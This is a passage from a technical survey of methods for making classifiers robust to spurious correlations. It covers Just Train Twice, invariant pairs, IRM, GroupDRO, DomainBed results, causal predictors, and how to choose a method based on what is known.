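Just Train Twice uses no group or environment labels in training. It first trains a model briefly with ERM and collects the training examples that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on all the data, counting each of those examples several times.

In the bird model, ERM misclassifies exactly the 5% of birds that are on the unusual background. Counting each of them 19 times makes the background agree with the label half the time, so the second model ignores it. Counting each of them 50 times instead would lower agreement to 27.5% and give the background a weight of −0.97, so the model would treat each background as evidence against the label it usually accompanies. Choosing the right number requires measuring worst-group accuracy, which usually means having validation data with group labels.

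Just Train Twice also assumes that the first model's mistakes come from the spurious feature. Suppose that in training, shape agrees with the label 80% of the time and the background only 75%, so ERM follows shape when the two conflict. Its mistakes are then the 20% of birds with a misleading shape. Counting these birds four times makes shape agree with the label half the time, so the second model uses only the background.

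### Eight objectives with and without pairs

Bai and colleagues compared several of these methods and tested whether pairs improve them. They trained linear classifiers on fixed CLIP features with eight training objectives. They used each objective alone, with a consistency penalty, and with GRIT's projection. The consistency penalty is a training term that grows with the difference between the model's outputs on the two members of a pair. The projection uses the pairs to estimate the spurious directions and removes them from the features before training, so the classifier cannot use them. Besides the methods above, the objectives include spectral decoupling, which discourages large scores; RDM, which matches the distribution of losses across environments; and Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across environments. The experiments used 240 pairs for Waterbirds and 256 for ColoredMNIST.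 The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Objective | Waterbirds, plain | Waterbirds, penalty | Waterbirds, projection | ColoredMNIST, plain | ColoredMNIST, penalty | ColoredMNIST, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | 52.1% | 66.8% | 70.1% | 17.0% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
| RDM | 52.8% | 78.6% | 76.3% | 40.0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
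| IRMv1 | 47.8% | 77.9% | 78.8% | 59.9% | 61.3% | 70.3% |
| V-REx | 48.3% | 78.1% | 81.0% | 54.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| Fishr | 47.2% | 76.7% | 80.8% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 68.9% |
| GroupDRO | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% | 30.9% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| LISA | 79.7% | 80.8% | 82.3% | 36.7% | 61.6% | 67.8% |

The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracies, and the ColoredMNIST figures are accuracies in the test environment.

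Projection beat the plain version in all 16 comparisons and the penalty in 15. The gain was smaller when the objective already performed well without it. On Waterbirds, projection added 17.4 points to ERM but only 2.1 to GroupDRO, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 3.1. Its advantage over the penalty for GroupDRO was 0.25 points, with an interval of −0.4 to 1.0, so the experiment does not show which of the two is better there. These intervals cover only variation between training runs on the same data and pairs. Results might vary more with a different set of pairs.

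On Waterbirds, ERM with projection, which uses pairs but no group labels, scored about ten points below plain GroupDRO, which uses the labels. This may be because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set. Removing the background does not correct that imbalance, whereas GroupDRO gives extra weight to any group on which the model performs badly.

### Why the rows are not like for like

The objectives used different information, so only comparisons within a row are fair. On Waterbirds, ERM and spectral decoupling used only bird labels. IRMv1, V-REx, Fishr and RDM also used each picture's background as its environment label, and GroupDRO and LISA used labels for all four combinations of bird and background.

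The choice of environments may explain why IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr did worse than ERM on Waterbirds. In the two-feature bird model, the ERM weights give the right probability for every picture. If one environment contains all the pictures over water and the other all the pictures over land, these weights are therefore the best in both environments. The losses are also equal, so neither IRM nor V-REx penalises the model. But the shape model violates IRM's condition, because a bird shaped like a waterbird is a waterbird 99% of the time over water and 17% of the time over land. Environment labels help only if the link between background and label varies across environments, and here the background is constant within each one.

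GroupDRO had the opposite problem on ColoredMNIST, where it grouped examples by label and training environment but not by colour. Colour matches the label at least 80% of the time in every group, so relying on colour lowers even the worst group's loss.

The settings for every row were also chosen using information about groups or unfamiliar environments. For Waterbirds, Bai and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose the number of directions to remove, the penalty strength and when to stop training. For ColoredMNIST, the validation data included a colour correlation that was absent from training. Even the plain ERM results therefore depend on having group labels for validation.

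Bai and colleagues measured how much this matters in an experiment on UrbanCars with 256 pairs, half of which changed the background and half the second object. They chose settings either by worst-group validation accuracy or by average validation accuracy, with each group weighted by its frequency in training. The table shows the resulting worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by training-weighted average |
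|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.4% | 15.3% |
| ERM with the projection's optimiser settings | 20.6% | 27.4% |
| Consistency penalty | 68.3% | 29.9% |
| Projection | 71.9% | 51.7% |

Models that use the spurious features score higher on the training-weighted average, so selecting by it usually led to the weakest penalty, which gave little benefit over ERM. Projection lost 20 points but stayed well ahead. Without group labels for validation, results are likely to be closer to those in the right-hand column.

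Group labels do not make model selection reliable either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examined corrected classifiers on the Follicles dataset. With true labels for the spurious feature, the model with the best validation score also did best on the test data. However, models with similar validation scores differed noticeably on the test data, and some did worse than the uncorrected classifier. With labels from an automatic method, validation scores no longer predicted test performance.

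### The evidence against causal methods

The results above come from datasets whose makers planted a spurious correlation and then reversed or removed it. On other datasets, ERM has been hard to beat. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets with several environments each, and compared nine algorithms on it under three rules for choosing settings. Carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the best published results on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since the intended test environment is unavailable during training.

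Later runs gave similar results. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reran many methods with DomainBed's default settings on pictures of objects in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs. ERM and GroupDRO both averaged 60.6% and IRM 58.0%, while the best of the listed methods reached 62.5%. On medical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that specialised methods significantly outperformed ERM only under extreme spurious correlations, where ERM did worse than chance once the correlation flipped. Even then, these methods performed far worse than a model trained without the spurious correlation.

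*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) identifies two reasons methods that seek invariant features underperform. Many make features similar across the training environments but not in unseen ones. Others achieve invariance beyond the training environments but lose useful information.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the underlying idea more directly. In 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and politics, they sorted the input variables by their likely causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causes. They classed obesity as only "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain, and high blood pressure as an effect. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of variables and tested them on new populations,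 such as people of a different race in the diabetes task.

Models that used every variable had the highest accuracy on both familiar and new populations in all 16 tasks, up to sampling error. Their accuracy fell no more on new populations than the accuracy of models restricted to causes. In the five tasks with identifiable effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy on new populations. In the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could test them, IRM, the family of methods that includes V-REx, and three other causal algorithms never did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal variables.

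This result is partly due to how little information the causal sets contained. For predicting death in hospital, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 variables as causes. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models restricted to causes predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. Such a model has little accuracy to lose when the population changes. The larger, arguably causal sets are a fairer test, and they also did not outperform the full set.

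### Do the benchmarks contain harmful correlations?

Relying on a spurious correlation lowers accuracy only if the correlation weakens enough in deployment. In the two-feature bird model, ERM follows the background, so its accuracy equals the share of birds whose background agrees with their label. It beats the shape model while that share is above 80%. ERM would therefore score five points higher than the shape model on a benchmark where agreement drops from 95% to 85%, even though it relies mainly on a spurious feature.

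Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks do not expose reliance on spurious features. They study a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data. They derive the conditions under which a change of distribution exposes this reliance, and show that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Their earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, which is that the spurious correlation must reverse or its signal must become much weaker relative to noise.

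Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that most of the audited image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two popular collections, still showed accuracy on the line. *Spawrious* (2023) made a similar observation about one WILDS dataset of satellite images. That dataset's test images come from later years than its training images, but they do not reverse the correlations seen in training.

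This makes ERM's benchmark wins weaker evidence that spurious correlations do little harm, but it does not show that causal methods would win on better benchmarks. A dataset chosen because ERM fails on it cannot show how often ERM fails in practice. Stanford HAI's example of a serious case is a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs from the chest tubes used to treat them. Such a model could miss patients who have not yet been treated, who most need a diagnosis.

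Averages can also hide failures within a benchmark. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for subsets where models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some subsets contained more than half of the test set. Because the method searches for this pattern, small subsets could easily be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for subsets this large whose members have something in common. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports one case in which chest X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs.

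### Causal variables that were not stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) offer another reply to Nastl and Hardt in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. For three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, they compared how much each variable's relationship to the outcome changed between populations. The relationship changed most for many of the supposed causes, including race and place of birth when predicting income. It hardly changed for many variables outside the causal set, so dropping them discarded stable information.

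They also simulated data from

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal variable, r is a set of other variables, and s is 1 in training. A model using all variables did better when s stayed at 1, and a model using x alone did better when s became −1. If the variables in r are independent with variance 1, and the noise has variance 1, the full model's squared error is 1 + (1 − s)²‖b‖² and the causal model's is 1 + s²‖b‖². The causal model therefore wins as soon as s falls below ½, well before the relationship reverses. The equation makes r influence y directly, though, so the simulation demonstrates the value of stable relationships and says little about causes as such.

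*When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2026) attributes the same results to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between environments. Other variables may then help because they carry information about the confounder, as the laboratory reading did in the example from Zuo and Wang. In one of the paper's comparisons, boosted decision trees reached 69.9% accuracy in new environments with the causal variables, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. IRM's accuracy rose in the same order, but only to 64.9%.

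Nastl and Hardt conclude that the assumptions behind causal methods rarely hold in data of this kind, though they do not dispute the theorems themselves. Machlanski and colleagues largely agree. In practice, variables should not be dropped merely because they are not causes of the label. Invariant pairs do not require dropping them, since the model can still use stable effects of the label.

### When a few deployment labels are available

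Worst-case guarantees are less useful to someone who can collect some labelled examples from the deployment site. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) studies this case for linear regression. In the paper's example, a model predicts skin cancer in a population with different skin tones. The known causes of the cancer should remain reliable predictors, but one symptom will not, and nobody knows whether a second symptom will. The two candidate models therefore use either the causes alone or the causes and the second symptom.

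Kostin and colleagues train the candidates on the large original dataset and use the deployment examples to choose between or combine them. With M candidates and n deployment examples, their procedure can match the best candidate if that candidate's error is lower than the others' by at least about log(M)/n, the original dataset is large enough, and the inputs have not shifted too far. If the difference in error is much smaller, no procedure can reliably find the best candidate. Larger changes in the causal mechanisms make the candidates' errors differ more, so causal knowledge helps most when these changes are large.

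The same approach could help with pairs. A team unsure whether habitat will remain informative could train one bird classifier with background pairs and one without, then use a few dozen labelled pictures from the new site to choose between them. The theorem does not cover classifiers, but the same reasoning applies, because the choice is easy when the two models' errors differ greatly and matters little when they are almost equal.

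### Choosing a method by what is known

The table lists the methods available for each kind of knowledge, and what theory promises if the stated conditions hold.

| What someone knows | Methods | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| the group of every training example | GroupDRO, LISA | for GroupDRO, loss on any mixture of the groups is at most that of the worst group, if each group looks the same in deployment |
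| the groups in a small dataset only | last-layer retraining; Just Train Twice, with the groups used for tuning | none in general; retraining needs stable features in the final layer, and Just Train Twice needs a first model whose mistakes reveal the rare groups |
| the environment of every training example | IRM, V-REx | for IRM in certain linear models, no reliance on spurious features if environments outnumber spurious dimensions |
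| what to ignore, and how to vary it | invariant pairs, with a penalty or projection | for projection with exact pairs and full coverage, no sensitivity to spurious shifts of any size; loss can still rise if the stable features change in frequency |
| what determines the label, and how to change it | label-flipping pairs | in the linear model of Joshi and He, the robust model, if edits change every stable feature and make up half the data |
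| a few labelled deployment examples | choosing among candidate models | in linear regression, error close to the best candidate's, if the candidates differ enough |
| none of these | ERM on all features | good average performance only on data like the training data |
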